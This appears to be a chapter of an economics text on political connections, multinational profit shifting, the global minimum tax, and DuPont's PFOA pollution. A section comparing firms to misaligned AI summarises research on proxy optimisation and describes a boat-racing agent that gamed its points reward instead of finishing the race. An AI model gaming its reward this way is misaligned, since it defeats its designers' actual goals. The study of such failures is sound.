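Researchers can study influence over a longer period in Italy, because local politicians there can keep jobs in private companies while in office. They also control many of the permits and licences that companies need. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, combined records of Italian firms, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014, and counted a firm as connected if it employed at least one local politician. In the average industry only 4.5% of firms were connected, but they accounted for a third of all employment (Microeconomic Insights' *Connecting to power*).

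In the 2018 working paper, Akcigit and colleagues compared firms of similar size and market share. They found that firms employing a high-ranking politician, such as a mayor, were about 24% less likely to close in a given year than firms with no political connections. Connected firms also grew their workforce about three percentage points faster each year than other firms, but their productivity grew slightly more slowly.

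Akcigit and colleagues compared firms that employed politicians from opposite sides of close local elections. Firms that employed a politician from the winning side then grew larger than firms that employed one from the losing side, but their productivity didn't grow any faster. The connections probably caused the extra growth. Companies that already expect to grow might hire politicians to help with permits, but that is unlikely to explain the difference here because luck largely decided which side won.

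Political connections could help a firm outgrow a more efficient competitor even if no one acts against that competitor. Suppose Wharf Paints and a rival both need a permit for a new drying oven. Wharf Paints employs a councillor and gets its permit in a month, while the rival waits a year. The town gets more paint than if both had waited, but Wharf Paints takes customers from a company that may be better at making paint. This further weakens the link between efficiency and growth, which is already loose in most countries.

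Akcigit and colleagues estimate that firms' political connections raise Italy's output by 1.2% because they ease the burden of bureaucracy. They also estimate that these connections reduce the present value of output by 3% because they make it harder for innovative firms to replace established ones. Both figures are rough estimates from a model, and the loss is harder to measure because it depends on inventions and companies that never appeared.

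The largest firms in each market employ the most politicians relative to their white-collar staff and apply for the fewest patents. This fits the idea that market leaders rely on political connections instead of innovation, but large American firms also innovate less for their size, so politics may not be the reason for the low number of patents.

Fewer new firms enter markets where political connections are common. Where the share of politically connected firms is ten percentage points higher, the entry rate, typically around 7%, is about 0.3 percentage points lower. The firms that enter these markets are more likely to employ a politician from the start. They may be adapting to conditions that the established firms created, or old and new firms may both be hiring politicians because the local bureaucracy is slow.

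## How firms plan their taxes

A company that dislikes a tax can ask the government to change it, as 93 American companies did before the tax holiday of 2004. It can also rearrange its affairs to owe less under existing law, which doesn't require any politician's consent. Rearranging works best for multinationals, which are groups of companies under common ownership that operate in several countries. Each country taxes the part of the group on its territory roughly as if it were a separate business, so a group can lower its total bill by changing which part records the profit. Economists call this profit shifting when the activity that earned the profit took place in another country.

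### Three ways to move a profit

Suppose Wharf Paints has grown into a multinational. It sells paint in Britain, which taxes profits at 25%, and has a subsidiary in a country that taxes them at 5%. Head office controls both companies, so it can set the prices they charge each other.

The group could start by changing its "transfer price" for pigment, which is the price one part of the group charges another. If the subsidiary makes pigment for £10 a litre and sells it to the British company for £12, it earns £2 a litre. If it charges £20 instead, another £8 of profit moves from Britain to the low-tax country, and the group saves £1.60 in tax on every litre. Most countries try to prevent this by requiring groups to use the price that unrelated companies would have agreed. That price is fairly easy to check for pigment, because plenty of unrelated companies buy and sell it.

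The subsidiary could also lend the British company £200 million at 6%. The British company then deducts £12 million of interest a year from its taxable profit, which saves it £3 million in tax, and the subsidiary pays £600,000 in tax on the interest it receives.

Or the group could transfer the Wharf name and recipes to the subsidiary, which would charge the British company a royalty to use them. This royalty is harder to police than the price of pigment, because no unrelated company has ever paid to use the Wharf name. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimate that interest accounts for only about 15% of the profit that multinationals shift, and payments for services, including the right to use patents and trademarks, for the rest.

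Suppose the British company earns £100 million before royalties and pays £80 million of it to the subsidiary. The table shows the tax in millions of pounds, first without the royalty, then with it, and then with a 15% minimum tax that has no exemptions.

| | Tax in Britain | Tax on the subsidiary's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No royalty | 25% of 100 = 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Royalty of 80 | 25% of 20 = 5 | 5% of 80 = 4 | 9 |
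| Royalty of 80, with a 15% minimum | 5 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 17 |

The royalty cuts the group's tax by £16 million without changing who makes the paint or who buys it. The minimum tax raises the rate on the subsidiary's £80 million by 10 percentage points to 15%, which takes back half of that saving. The group still saves £8 million because the £80 million would have been taxed at 25% without the royalty.

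### The wording of a rule and its purpose

Tax evasion is illegal. Wharf Paints would be evading tax if it hid some of its sales or forged an invoice. Tax avoidance means paying less tax through legal arrangements, so the royalty is avoidance as long as the company reports it honestly and can defend its size. Some cases are close to the legal limit. If a court later decides that the royalty was too high, the company will owe more tax and perhaps a penalty, but it has not necessarily committed a crime.

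Legal tax avoidance can still defeat the purpose of a rule. Countries let companies deduct royalties because paying an outside inventor for a patent makes a company poorer. The wording usually also covers royalties paid to a subsidiary, even though these leave the group as a whole no poorer.

Patent boxes, which are special low tax rates on income from patents and similar property, are a clearer case. They are supposed to encourage local research, and about a dozen countries had them in 2015. *The "Missing Profits of Nations" Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion* describes an EU study of their effects. In most cases, multinationals moved their patents to the country with the patent box, which the rules rewarded, but the number of inventors there did not grow to match. The study also found that governments could reverse this effect by giving the low rate only to companies that did research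 locally. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates international tax rules, later made such a link part of its standards.

The government of a small country may knowingly welcome patents whose inventors work elsewhere, since even a 5% tax on £80 million raises £4 million. Tørsløv and colleagues find that tax havens collect more corporate tax, relative to national income, than countries with higher rates do. The foreign rule may therefore be working as intended, even though the royalty defeats the purpose of the British one.

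Imprecisely worded legislation can also hurt taxpayers. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Tax And The City* (2026), describes a recent British ruling, *Hunt*, as a reminder that taxpayers can't rely on judges to rewrite imperfect legislation.

### How much profit do multinationals shift?

Companies don't publish how much profit they shift, so researchers have to infer it. Using official statistics for 2015, Tørsløv and colleagues compared the ratio of pre-tax profit to wages at foreign-owned companies with the ratio at local companies in the same tax haven.

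Local companies in tax havens typically earned 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar of wages, about the same as local companies elsewhere. Foreign-owned companies in Ireland earned $8 for each dollar of wages, and those in Puerto Rico earned more than $16. In high-tax countries, foreign-owned companies were slightly less profitable than local ones.

The method assumes that without profit shifting, foreign-owned companies in a haven would make the same profit per pound of wages as local ones. Suppose Wharf Paints' subsidiary there pays £2 million in wages and reports a profit of £80 million. If local companies make 40p of profit per pound of wages, the subsidiary's expected profit is £800,000, and the method counts the other £79.2 million as shifted.

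Across 41 havens, this comes to $616 billion, or 36% of multinational profits, which here means only the profits that groups earn outside their home country. The shifted amount was about 5% of all corporate profits. American groups shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and other groups about a quarter.

Tørsløv and colleagues also used a second method with different data. They looked for havens that export far more of the services involved in profit shifting, or receive far more interest from related companies, than expected based on other countries. This gave an estimate of $646 billion.

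Foreign-owned companies might be more profitable for reasons other than profit shifting, such as being larger or using more machinery. When Tørsløv and colleagues roughly doubled the profitability they expected of these companies, their estimate of profits shifted to tax havens fell to $506 billion. Allowing for differences in machinery changed the estimate by no more than 7% in either direction. The estimate ranged from 22% of multinational profits with every assumption at its most cautious to 43% with every assumption at its least cautious.

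The history of American multinationals supports this interpretation. In the 1960s and 1970s, their subsidiaries were about as profitable in tax havens as elsewhere. By 2015, the subsidiaries earned $3.46 for each dollar of wages in havens, compared with 46 cents elsewhere. Differences in industry or research spending did not explain the gap. Only 8% of the research staff at their foreign subsidiaries worked in havens.

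### Objections to the estimate

Hodge, writing for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, criticised an earlier draft that put the share at 40%. Hodge mainly objected that the method counts the profits from ideas but does not count them as capital. At the time, Facebook was worth over $500 billion and had about 25,000 employees, while General Motors was worth just over $50 billion and had about 180,000. Hodge argued that, by a measure based on wages, Facebook would seem to be taking profits from General Motors. Patents and software also lose value much faster than factories, so they have to earn a higher return to be worth the investment.

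This explains well why a software company earns more per worker than a car maker, but not why subsidiaries in havens are so much more profitable than subsidiaries elsewhere in the same industry. The haven subsidiaries may own the patents, in which case the profits legally belong to them. But if chemists in Britain invented the primer, and the subsidiary owns the patent only because head office transferred it, the question is whether the profit should be attributed to Britain or to the haven. The draft had treated all such profits as shifted, which Hodge called circular. Hodge is right that the method would wrongly count profits from a patent that a group had really developed in a haven as shifted. But havens have so few research staff that such patents probably can't account for much of the total.

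Hodge also thought the list of havens was too broad. It put Ireland, Belgium and the Netherlands, which have conventional tax systems, alongside Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which had no corporate income tax at the time. According to the draft's figures, profit shifting cost European countries about 12% of their corporate tax revenue, but havens outside the EU accounted for only 3%. Hodge saw this as ordinary tax competition between neighbours, like rich New Yorkers moving to Florida.

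The published paper partly answers this. Belgium, the most doubtful case, accounts for 2% of the total, and about half of the profits that leave EU countries end up outside the EU after passing through places such as Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The comparison with Florida is also too favorable to the companies, because a New Yorker has to live in Florida to get its tax rate, while Wharf Paints can get a lower rate without moving its chemists.

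A more technical objection is that some US government statistics count some foreign profits twice, because American multinationals often own one foreign company through another. Suppose an American group owns a Dutch company that earns $45 million, and the Dutch company owns a German one that earns $280 million. The statistics record the German profit once in Germany and again in the Netherlands as "equity income", so the total comes to $605 million instead of $325 million. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, calculated that $681 billion of the $1,016 billion of foreign net income in the 2016 statistics was equity income of this kind, much of it in havens. When they corrected an influential estimate by the economist Kimberly Clausing, the estimated share of US corporate tax revenue lost to profit shifting fell from 30% to 45% down to 4% to 8%.

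This weakens the 36% estimate much less. Tørsløv and colleagues replied that they had used a different measure of profit that excludes equity income. Blouin and Robinson accept that this measure resembles the one they recommend. The two measures give similar totals, but they can differ widely for a single country such as the Netherlands.

Blouin and Robinson also distrust a correction that affects the estimate more. Irish, Dutch and Luxembourg statistics show lower profits for American-owned companies in those countries than American statistics do. Tørsløv and colleagues trusted the American figures and raised the havens' figures to match. Blouin and Robinson warn that researchers who misunderstand the American accounting rules can wrongly conclude from such comparisons that profits are missing. Without the corrections to the havens' data, the estimate falls to $507 billion, or about 30%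 of multinational profits.

Studies that use individual companies' accounts tend to find less shifting. In a typical result cited by Blouin and Robinson, a company with $1 million of profit in a country would move another $80,000 there if that country cut its tax rate from 35% to 25%. But these studies miss much of the profit in havens, where companies often don't have to publish accounts. Apple earned €55.3 billion worldwide in 2016, but researchers using the most common database could trace only €2 billion of it to particular subsidiaries.

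Newer estimates often rely on the country-by-country reports of profits and taxes that large multinationals now have to give tax authorities. The reports cover small and poor countries that the older statistics left out, but they have their own double-counting problem. Until the OECD clarified its rules, some companies counted dividends from their own subsidiaries as profit. The method behind Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) corrects for this in the data for 2016 to 2019.

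Even if 36% is right, it is easy to misread. In *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations*, Forstater (2018) warned that people might mistake such percentages for the revenue that governments could gain. In a related article, Forstater estimated that multinationals' foreign profits equal about 3% of the world economy. The tax they pay on those profits equals about 0.4% of the world economy, or slightly more than 1% of all government revenue. Ending profit shifting would therefore raise a lot of money, but it would not transform public finances in most countries.

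### Do firms pay as little tax as they can?

It makes more sense to ask whether companies take every opportunity to end up with more money after tax than whether they minimise their tax, since a company could minimise its tax by making no profit. If all companies took every such opportunity, and all had the same ones, their tax rates would be similar.

Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew found in *Long-Run Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2008) that American companies pay very different tax rates over the long run. They divided the total tax that each of about 2,000 companies paid over ten years by its pre-tax profit over the same period, because a refund or a delayed payment can distort a single year's figure. The average rate was about 30%, when the federal rate was 35%. Roughly a quarter of the companies kept their rate below 20% over the decade, while many others paid close to the full rate or more.

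Avoiding tax costs money, so the spread doesn't prove that the companies paying more were careless or public-spirited. If Wharf Paints earns £100 million, the royalty saves it £16 million, which easily covers the lawyers' fees. A company that earns £1 million and moves the same share of its profit saves only £160,000, which may not. World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment* likewise reports that some multinationals do best by shifting all the profit they can, some by shifting part of it, and some by shifting none. A company may also pay a low rate because it built a lot of factories and claimed the deductions that lawmakers had created for that purpose, rather than through clever avoidance.

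Better evidence comes from companies that changed their tax planning while their opportunities to avoid tax stayed the same. British law required companies to disclose where all their subsidiaries were, but many of the 100 largest companies on the London stock exchange had not. Around 2010 the charity ActionAid publicised this and pressed them to comply. In *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (2016), Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde compared the companies ActionAid had criticised with the rest of the 100. Relative to the rest, the criticised companies disclosed more, cut back their use of subsidiaries in tax havens, and paid tax at higher rates than before.

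These companies could have afforded to pay more tax all along. They may have started paying more because they feared losing customers, in which case they were still pursuing profit but had added up the costs differently. Or their directors may have disliked seeing their names in the newspapers. Shareholders would bear most of the cost of the extra tax, so avoiding the publicity could be another comfort for directors of the kind that Jensen and Meckling described. Either way, the companies gave up tax savings that were still legally available to them. Some companies probably also miss tax savings because they never look for them, just as most of the Texas power companies missed easier profits.

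### The 15% minimum

Governments responded to profit shifting with a 2021 agreement that more than 135 countries joined. It sets a minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue above €750 million and applies it separately in each country where a group operates.

A low-tax country may not want to collect the extra tax, so the agreement gives other countries the right to collect it. In the Wharf Paints example, the country where the subsidiary is based can collect the extra £8 million through a "domestic top-up tax". If it doesn't, Britain, where the parent company is based, can collect the money under the "income inclusion rule". If Britain doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

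This gives the low-tax country a strong reason to introduce a domestic top-up tax. Its revenue rises from £4 million to £12 million because it collects the £8 million that Britain would otherwise take, and Wharf Paints pays the same total. Israeli finance officials made this argument to their parliament, warning that any tax companies did not pay in Israel would go to other countries, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026).

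GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), a guide by an alliance of professional advisers, explains that a group can exclude some profit from the top-up tax, based on its payroll and physical assets in a country. If this covered £5 million of the subsidiary's profit, the top-up would fall from £8 million to £7.5 million. A subsidiary with hardly any staff or physical assets can exclude almost nothing.

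### The American exemption

Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that multinationals fought the tax, complaining that complying with the rules cost far more than the tax itself. Governments made the change that helped American companies most. In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement by executive order. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* quotes his objection that it allowed "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income". His administration demanded an exemption for American companies, and Republicans in Congress threatened to retaliate against foreign companies if other countries refused.

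The threat was a clause in a large American tax bill. The clause, section 899, targeted countries whose taxes Washington considered unfair. On 28 June 2025, the G7 (2025), seven large rich economies, accepted the principle that corporate groups with an American parent should be fully exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. Its statement called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to this understanding.

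The wider group of 147 countries and territories adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026. In principle, any country with suitable taxes of its own can qualify, but so far only the United States has. The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes, so if Wharf Paints were an American group and the subsidiary's country had such a tax, the group would still pay £17 million.

If that country had no domestic top-up, Britain and the others could no longer collect the missing £8 million. The group would face only the American minimum tax on foreign profits. *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (Milin and Georges, 2026) puts that tax at 12.6% to 14%, but treats the lower rate as less important than the way the United States applies it. American groups add up their foreign profits before comparing their tax with the minimum, so high taxes in one country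 can make up for low taxes in another. Wharf Paints has paid £9 million in tax on combined profits of £100 million. Even at a rate of 15%, it would owe only £6 million more, because it gets credit for the £2 million it paid above the minimum in Britain. Its total tax would be £15 million instead of £17 million, giving it more reason to keep using the low-tax country.

American companies had opposed the tax, and McLeish (2026), of their main lobby, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, praised the negotiators for a "historic multilateral agreement". But the American government also had its own reasons to want the exemption. When another country collects a top-up from an American group, that country keeps the money. In *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*, the US Treasury said that the agreement protected the country's sovereignty over its own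 companies' operations, as well as tax credits that Congress had approved for research. The Biden administration had already raised the complaint about research credits, even though it supported the minimum tax. Companies may have helped persuade both administrations, but showing that they caused the exemption would require evidence that officials would have settled for less without them.

Other governments had their own motives for agreeing. Many American companies book large profits in Ireland. In its *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026), the Government of Ireland emphasised stability and certainty for businesses and noted that the countries will review the arrangement in 2029.

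### How companies and governments have adapted

By mid-2026, about 65 countries and territories had adopted the minimum tax or taken active steps towards it, according to an OECD count that Globes cites. In November, Ireland's parliament was considering a bill that would apply the American exemption from the start of 2026 but keep the Irish domestic top-up (Legal 500, *Irish Finance Bill*, 2026). The Irish government expects the 15% rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2 December 2026). Saudi Arabia will introduce a domestic top-up in January 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Saudi Arabia to impose 15% minimum top-up tax on multinational companies*, 2026). Domestic top-ups apply to American groups too, so much of the system remains in place despite the exemption.

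GGI's advisers tell companies that seeking the lowest tax rate works less well than it used to, and that they should look at incentives and at where they have real staff and equipment. American companies have another reason to shift less profit abroad. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, write that before 2018 the United States taxed companies' domestic profits at 35% and their foreign profits at 0%. The rates are now 21% and about 14%. Moving $80 million of profit abroad used to save $28 million and now saves $5.6 million. The saving shrank because of changes in American law, and would have done so without the global agreement. However, companies may also be less afraid of getting caught, because the American tax authority lost 27% of its staff during 2025.

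Governments that can no longer compete through very low rates can compete through subsidies and credits. Israeli lawmakers feared that the minimum tax would drive large companies away, so in December 2025 the finance ministry proposed new incentives for technology companies. Ireland refunds 35% of what companies spend on research, and its November bill would make the scheme more generous. The January agreement made such competition easier by protecting some incentives from the top-up, within a limit based on payroll or physical assets. Milin and Georges argue that the concession went further than necessary and will mostly help rich countries, which have higher wages and more factories. Incentives for research or production at least reward activity in the country, while a low rate on royalties may not.

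Governments have also looked for gaps in the wording of the minimum tax. Suppose the country where Wharf Paints has its subsidiary charges an extra £8 million, but only to companies that would otherwise pay a top-up somewhere else. Wharf Paints still pays £17 million in total, the country keeps the extra £8 million, and every other company there goes on paying 5%. An approved domestic top-up has much the same effect, but it has to follow the common rules, and other countries will review it. The countries in the agreement decided in September 2026 that a tax which applies only because of another country's top-up will generally not count towards the 15%, as Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) explains. Britain could then still collect its £8 million, and Wharf Paints would pay both charges. The countries promised further guidance by the end of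 December on less obvious versions of such taxes.

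## When profit and human interests diverge

Wharf Paints can raise its profit by making a primer that lasts longer or by dumping solvent into the river. Economists can say fairly precisely when pursuing profit will benefit other people, and so also where to expect it to conflict with their interests.

### How profit-seeking can serve customers

Suppose several companies sell primer to boatyards. Each can make a tin for £10, and one charges £14. A rival can win its customers by charging £13, and others can undercut the rival, until the price is close to £10. After that, a company can earn more only by cutting its costs or by making a primer that boatyards will pay extra for. Once the others copy the improvement, competition passes the gain on to boatyards. Boatyards benefit even if nobody at the companies cares about them.

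The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics describes the ideal version of this process. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, set out its conditions. People must be able to trade everything that matters to them, including future goods and effects on third parties. Trading must cost nothing, everyone must know the relevant facts, and nobody can have market power. Voluntary trade then leads to a "Pareto efficient" outcome, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing.

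An efficient outcome can still be harsh. It may be efficient for yacht owners to have all the paint and fishermen none, because markets give little weight to people with little to spend. A second theorem shows that a society can reach any distribution it wants by first changing who owns what and then letting ideal markets work.

Real markets never meet all these conditions, but they can still benefit customers greatly. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, by the American think tank ITIF, cites the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that innovators capture only about 2.2% of the total benefit from their innovations. ITIF argues that high profits on successful products also have to pay for failures. Only 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, so a drug company has to fund about seven attempts for each success.

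Nordhaus's figure is about innovation, though, and firms can also profit without inventing anything. Wharf Paints would keep every penny of the £5,000 a year it saves by tipping solvent into the river. There are several ways in which a firm can profit at other people's expense:

- Some costs fall on outsiders. Wharf Paints and a boatyard agree on the price of primer, but the trout farmer whose fish die has no say in it. This is an externality.
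- A firm may have market power. Suppose boatyards buy 100,000 tins minus 1,000 for every pound on the price. If Wharf Paints is the only supplier and each tin costs £10 to make, it earns most by charging £55. A boatyard that would gladly pay £40 goes without.
- Customers may lack information. When repair shops pay mechanics for each completed repair, some mechanics tell customers that their cars need work when they don't.
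- Limited liability caps what the owners can lose. If Wharf Paints has assets of £300,000 and a spill would do £2 million of damage, its owners have no financial reason to worry about the other £1.7 million.
- Firms can influence the rules that are supposed to solve these problems, for example by persuading lawmakers to exempt existing factories from a new pollution limit.

### The misalignment argument

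People who compare corporations with badly designed AI systems combine these failures into a more general argument:

1. The firm pursues a target that it can measure, such as profit.
2. The target leaves out some things that people value.
3. The firm is able enough to exploit the difference.
4. Nothing outside the firm corrects the difference.

If all of this is true, the firm will tend to damage whatever its target leaves out whenever that helps it meet the target.

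The argument relies on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Suppose head office judges each paint factory by how few complaints it gets. The factory with the fewest complaints may just have been lucky, and one with none may have lost its customers. A manager can also lower the count by taking the phone number off the tins or recording complaints as "enquiries". The number of complaints was a useful guide to the paint's quality before anyone's bonus depended on it.

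Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In one example, the designers of a website that ranks posts care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The site's true value is A + B + C + D, but users have limited attention, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. The site does best by scoring 5 on each, for a total of 20. But diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B.

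Suppose the site begins with low revenue and engagement, and the system gradually shifts attention towards them.

| | A and B, each | C and D, each | Target (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the target and the true value rise together, so the designers have good reason to think the system is working. Then the true value falls below its starting level while the target keeps improving.

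Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that pursuing a target that omits even one thing people value can eventually make them worse off without limit. This requires that the things people value compete for limited resources, the omitted ones can fall far enough, and gains elsewhere cannot make up for an unlimited loss of any one of them.

### Does the argument fit firms?

Many firms don't pursue profit single-mindedly. Some managers prefer a quiet life, and some founders write other goals into their companies. Even in these firms, measurable goals can crowd out the rest. If head office checks a manager's costs every month and nobody checks the local river for pollution, the manager will probably pay more attention to costs.

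The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that weaker incentives can be better for this reason. A school may do well to pay its teachers a fixed salary even if it could easily reward them for test scores, because a bonus would draw them away from teaching creative problem-solving. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, similarly favour AI designs that limit how hard a system pursues its target. One such design picks an action from the best few per cent instead of always taking the one with the highest score. In a company, a manager who avoids effort may waste shareholders' money but may also be slower to find profitable ways of harming the company's neighbours.

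Profit may also leave out less of what people value than it seems to, because it depends on anything that customers, workers or courts can make a firm pay for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted that when Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company had reasons to care beyond the ethics of its staff and shareholders, since customers, investors and advertisers cared too. If boatyards refuse to buy from polluters, polluting the river affects Wharf Paints' profit even though the river appears nowhere in its accounts.

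Cross and colleagues describe Neth's related 2026 objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only targets that completely ignore some of the things people value. A target could instead respond to all of them in a simplified way, as profit might in a well-regulated economy.

A target that is right about nearly every outcome can still be dangerous. Cross and colleagues describe a system that controls two switches on a railway. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only the second train at 0.7, turning only the first at 0.4, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The system's target assigns the same values to the first three outcomes but assigns 1 to the crash, so the system crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues proved that if people consider no outcome perfect, a target that is wrong about just one outcome can be disastrous.

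That result shows only that a disastrous error is possible. If errors were random, most would probably be less harmful than this one. But the errors in a firm's target are not random, because firms gain from leaving out costs that fall on other people, and some lobby to keep those costs out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why it is hard to write a better target. Economists call a contract "complete" if it specifies what each party should do, and what they get for it, in every situation that could arise. Real contracts are almost never complete. A farmer who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 probably doesn't mean to promise them even if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten ones. People leave such conditions out because they don't think of them, because writing everything down would take too long, or because no court could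 check whether a condition was met. Sometimes they deliberately leave a gap so they can renegotiate later or a judge can fill it.

People who write reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behavior, have much the same difficulties. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit targets without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

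But an incomplete contract need not lead to disaster. Suppose you pay someone for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. She walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it. She knows you could charge her for the damage or refuse to hire her again, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that contracts work because law and custom fill in what the wording leaves out.

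Firms employ people who know that things outside the firm's targets matter, which is a good reason to expect firms to behave better than those targets imply. This reason is weaker if the person who would object doesn't know about the harm, or if her manager can overrule her. Firms can also exploit a gap between the wording of a rule and its purpose, as some do with tax law.

Firms' limited abilities offer some protection too. Most of the Texas power companies couldn't find the profitable bids that a simple rule would have given them. However, many harmful ways of making money don't require much intelligence. Tipping solvent into a river is easier than treating it, and a company can ignore a safety problem without any planning.

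Much therefore depends on outside correction. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can benefit from an imperfect target if they keep changing it in response to what the system does. Governments do something similar when they tax a pollutant or raise a fine. Many economists seem to think this works reasonably well. In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, 47% disagreed that profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities, and 30% agreed.

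But anyone who wants to correct a firm in this way has to know what it is doing, and the only people who know may be inside the firm.

### DuPont and the drinking water

DuPont, one of America's oldest and most respected companies, used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, its non-stick coating. From 1951 to 2013 it released PFOA into the air, land and water around its plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017) uses internal documents from lawsuits to examine whether this pollution made financial sense for DuPont, and concludes that it probably did.

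The revised version of Shapira and Zingales's paper (2026) concentrates on a May 1984 meeting of DuPont executives. By then the company's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, didn't break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 DuPont had monitored the babies of seven women who worked with PFOA, and two of the babies had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. The company had since found PFOA in local tap water.

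The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments wanted to stop. The executives decided to carry on as before, and the company then more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, in 1984 dollars:

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
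| Cost of burning the waste | $18.8 million |
| Harm to local people's health | at least $369 million |
| Penalties DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |

An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Preventing the pollution this way would have cost about a twentieth as much as the estimated harm. That estimate is deliberately low, because it covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and the six diseases that an independent panel of scientists later linked to PFOA. It leaves out environmental damage and the suffering of people who survived.

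DuPont could have kept its Teflon profits and burned the waste, so for its shareholders the choice came down to the cost of the incinerator against the penalties they could expect. If p is the chance of being caught and punished, polluting was more profitable as long as

p × $100 million < $18.8 million,

which means that p had to be below about 19%.

DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, but so late that the penalties were worth little in 1984 terms. Shapira and Zingales discounted them at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term US government debt at the time. At that rate, a company could cover a dollar due in 2017 by setting aside less than five cents in 1984. Discounted this way, the main payments are roughly as follows.

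| Year | Reason | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Settlement with residents, including a health study and medical monitoring | $457 million | $64 million |
| 2005 | Failing to report risks to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |

If DuPont had faced the same penalties ten years sooner, their 1984 value would have been $255 million, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of punishment was below 7.4%.

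The 19% figure depends on debatable assumptions. It leaves out lost business, and if executives had also expected to lose $100 million because of a damaged reputation, the threshold would have been about 9%. But ten-year government bonds paid 13.5% in May 1984, and discounting at that rate would raise the threshold to about 27%.

Nobody knows how likely the executives thought it was that DuPont would be held to account. Shapira and Zingales think they probably put the chance below 19%, because it took four lucky events. A family of farmers whose cattle had died found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection, and he knew where to look because he normally defended chemical companies. One of DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails about PFOA without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical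 monitoring before they became ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which made a study of about 65,000 people possible. If each of these events had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

This calculation is not very convincing. Almost any event looks unlikely if you multiply the chances of enough of the details that led to it, and other lawyers might have succeeded in another way. Some of the luck also had more effect on how much DuPont paid than on whether it paid. There is better evidence that a chemical company in 1984 could reasonably have expected to keep a secret. In 1991, the EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks they had kept to themselves, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

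The executives may not have made any such calculation. The memo from the meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels, though it left out important evidence. Shapira and Zingales don't claim that the documents prove a conscious decision to harm people, but do show that executives avoided finding out more. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Whatever their reasoning, the figures show how a company could expect to profit from pollution that would have been cheap to prevent.

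The outside checks on DuPont all failed because they needed information that the company controlled. Residents couldn't sue over PFOA, a chemical they had never heard of. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, let the EPA restrict chemicals already in use only if the agency had evidence of substantial risk, and DuPont had that evidence. The company reported PFOA to regulators under several different names. It had set its own safety limit for drinking water at 1 part per billion, but when tests found higher levels, a team appointed by DuPont and the state regulator raised the limit to 150 parts per billion.

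Reputation wasn't much of a deterrent either, because by the time the story came out, the people who had run DuPont in 1984 had died, retired or escaped blame.

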